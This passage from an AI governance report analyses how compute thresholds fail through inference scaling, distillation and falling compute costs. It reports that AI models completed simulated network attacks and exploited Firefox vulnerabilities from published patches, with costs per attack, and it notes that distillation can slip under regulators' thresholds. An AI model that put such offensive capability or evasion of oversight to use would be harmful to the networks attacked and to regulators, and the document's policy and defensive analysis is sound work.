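None of this shows how soon followers will match the latest leaders. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview had completed in April. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had warned in July that the lag it measured didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat that spring's jumps.

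### Inference scaling

Hacking tests are one way to measure how much a model gains by computing for longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. Rerunning the tasks it had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens each, raised that task length to 10.5 hours.

This gain equals about ten months of progress at the rate the same study measured, a doubling every 5.7 months. A follower could in principle make up its whole lag by spending more on inference. The real gain is probably smaller, because retrying only the failed tasks also gives the model another chance to succeed by luck, and the leader can buy more inference too.

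One long attack attempt doesn't need a large data center. AISI put the price of a simulated attack using 100 million tokens at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $2 an hour, $85 rents one H100 for less than two days. A one-terabyte model needs the memory of about 16 H100s, so an attacker would more likely rent a small cluster for a few hours. A chip register or training license wouldn't stop this if the model were already available to download.

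But longer inference can't fully replace a better model. GLM-5.2 stalled in the simulated attack even though it could use up to 100 million tokens.

Doing the same task many times requires large data centers. A million attempts at GLM-5.2's price would cost $46 million, about as much as renting 11,000 H100s for 90 days. An automated research laboratory with thousands of copies of a model working around the clock would need computing power on a similar scale. Barnett therefore thinks that a dangerous amount of inference scaling might be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. Chips for this are also scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

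### Distillation

Distillation takes little compute for followers because a small student model learns from solutions that a larger teacher model has already found, instead of finding them by trial and error.

Suppose a developer collects a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each from a trillion-parameter teacher model. By the usual approximations, generating those 10 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Training an existing 100-billion-parameter open-weight model on them takes another 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in 11 days at 40% utilization. The total is about 1/4,000 of a 10^26 FLOP threshold.

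Training the teacher still required a large data center, and a regulator can attach conditions to that training run, but the student's developer doesn't need such a data center. If the developer buys ordinary access to the teacher, even the compute that produces the solutions may belong to the teacher's owner. Distillation therefore strengthens the access effect much more than the performance effect.

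Counting the teacher's compute toward the student's total wouldn't work well either. If all the compute used to train the teacher counted, a small company that trained a customer-service model on a few thousand answers from GPT-5 could need a frontier license. If only the compute used to write the answers counted, almost no student would reach the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that none of the EU, the UK and the United States has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation to avoid a threshold.

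The owner of a teacher model has more control over distillation than a chip supplier does. It can identify customers, limit how much text each one collects, and close accounts that send millions of systematic queries. Regulators could require these measures, but only for models available solely through a company's own service. Anyone can distill an open-weight model in private. Outsiders can't distill a model that its developer hasn't released, unless they steal it, so a testing period before release also delays the models distilled from it.

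### Moving the threshold

Regulators could respond in four main ways, and each has a different weakness.

| Option | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Finding and checking smaller training runs | The dangerous run needs too few chips to find |
| Index it to the frontier | Reliable figures for the largest runs | The danger begins at a fixed level |
| Monitor large-scale inference | Records of which models large clusters run | A few chips are enough to do harm |
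| Build defenses during the delay | Early warning, and access to good models for defenders | Attack is much easier than defense, or defenses take too long |

As the compute needed for a given dangerous capability falls, the natural response is to lower the threshold. To cover Kimi K2.5, regulators would have had to lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP about 17-fold within seven months of Grok 4's release. Each reduction also brings in smaller companies and runs that are easier to hide. At *g* = 3, a run that needs 32,000 H100s would need only one after a little over nine years, and at *g* = 10 after four and a half. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible by the time one consumer chip can train a dangerous model. It would probably fail well before that, when the necessary cluster became too small for intelligence agencies to find.

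Under a dynamic threshold like the one Cohere suggests, regulators would need to know the size of the largest training runs, so they would have to require developers to report them and then check the reports. They would also need a legal formula for updating the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission update its threshold but gives no automatic formula. The paper cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

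Indexing the threshold to the largest run lets a dangerous capability fall below it sooner. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and a capability first appears in a run of 10^27 FLOP. The threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and rises fivefold a year, while the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of *g* a year. At *g* = 3 the two meet after ten months, compared with 2.1 years for a fixed threshold. At *g* = 10 they meet after seven months. These delays are the same as for the follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, because that follower is the company an indexed threshold exempts.

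Falling compute needs matter less if the compute threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, because regulators could at least learn from tests of the leading models which capabilities will soon need less compute.

### Watching inference and building defenses

Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference once a dangerous model exists. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons or automating AI research, or they could verify that chips run only approved models. The first would probably mean looking at what users ask, which seriously intrudes on their privacy. The second could avoid this, but it requires a list of approved models and chips that let inspectors verify what is running on them. That verification technology isn't ready for large clusters.

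Monitoring would still help against harm that depends on scale. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer's compute also limits how many copies of a model it can run, so a cloud company could quickly shrink a dangerous deployment by withdrawing chips. Monitoring would do little about a single attacker with 16 chips. It may also be useful only briefly for any one level of ability, because models that fit on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025).

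The remaining option is to accept that a capability will spread and prepare for it. For hacking, defenders would have about four to seven months to do so. Developers would have to test their models early and tell governments what they find, and the people who maintain important software would need access to the best models before attackers had anything similar. The performance effect helps defenders here, because the leading companies have better models and enough compute to run many copies.

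*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backward from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. Using AI to find more flaws makes this problem worse unless users get the fixes faster, because every published fix gives attackers a clue.

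October 2026 also brought so many disclosures of serious vulnerabilities that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) cites reports that emergency responders were under strain, but thinks this looks like the system working, with more people and money going into repairs. Responders may be under strain even if the system is working. A few months is long enough to fix a well-maintained browser, but probably not a hospital's old equipment.

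Defenders may be worse off in biology. Pilz and colleagues observe that a model that is very good at predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. Governments can instead control the physical materials, for instance by requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. This doesn't depend on who has which model, so it could keep working after a compute threshold has failed, though only against attacks that need those materials.

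For dangers with no adequate defense, Pilz and colleagues consider a pause in frontier development or a moratorium on particular research. If only the leading companies paused, followers would keep catching up, and those four months behind could reach the leaders' level before a six-month pause ended. A longer pause would have to cover the followers too, with close oversight of much smaller amounts of compute. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even this would fully control the spread of capabilities.
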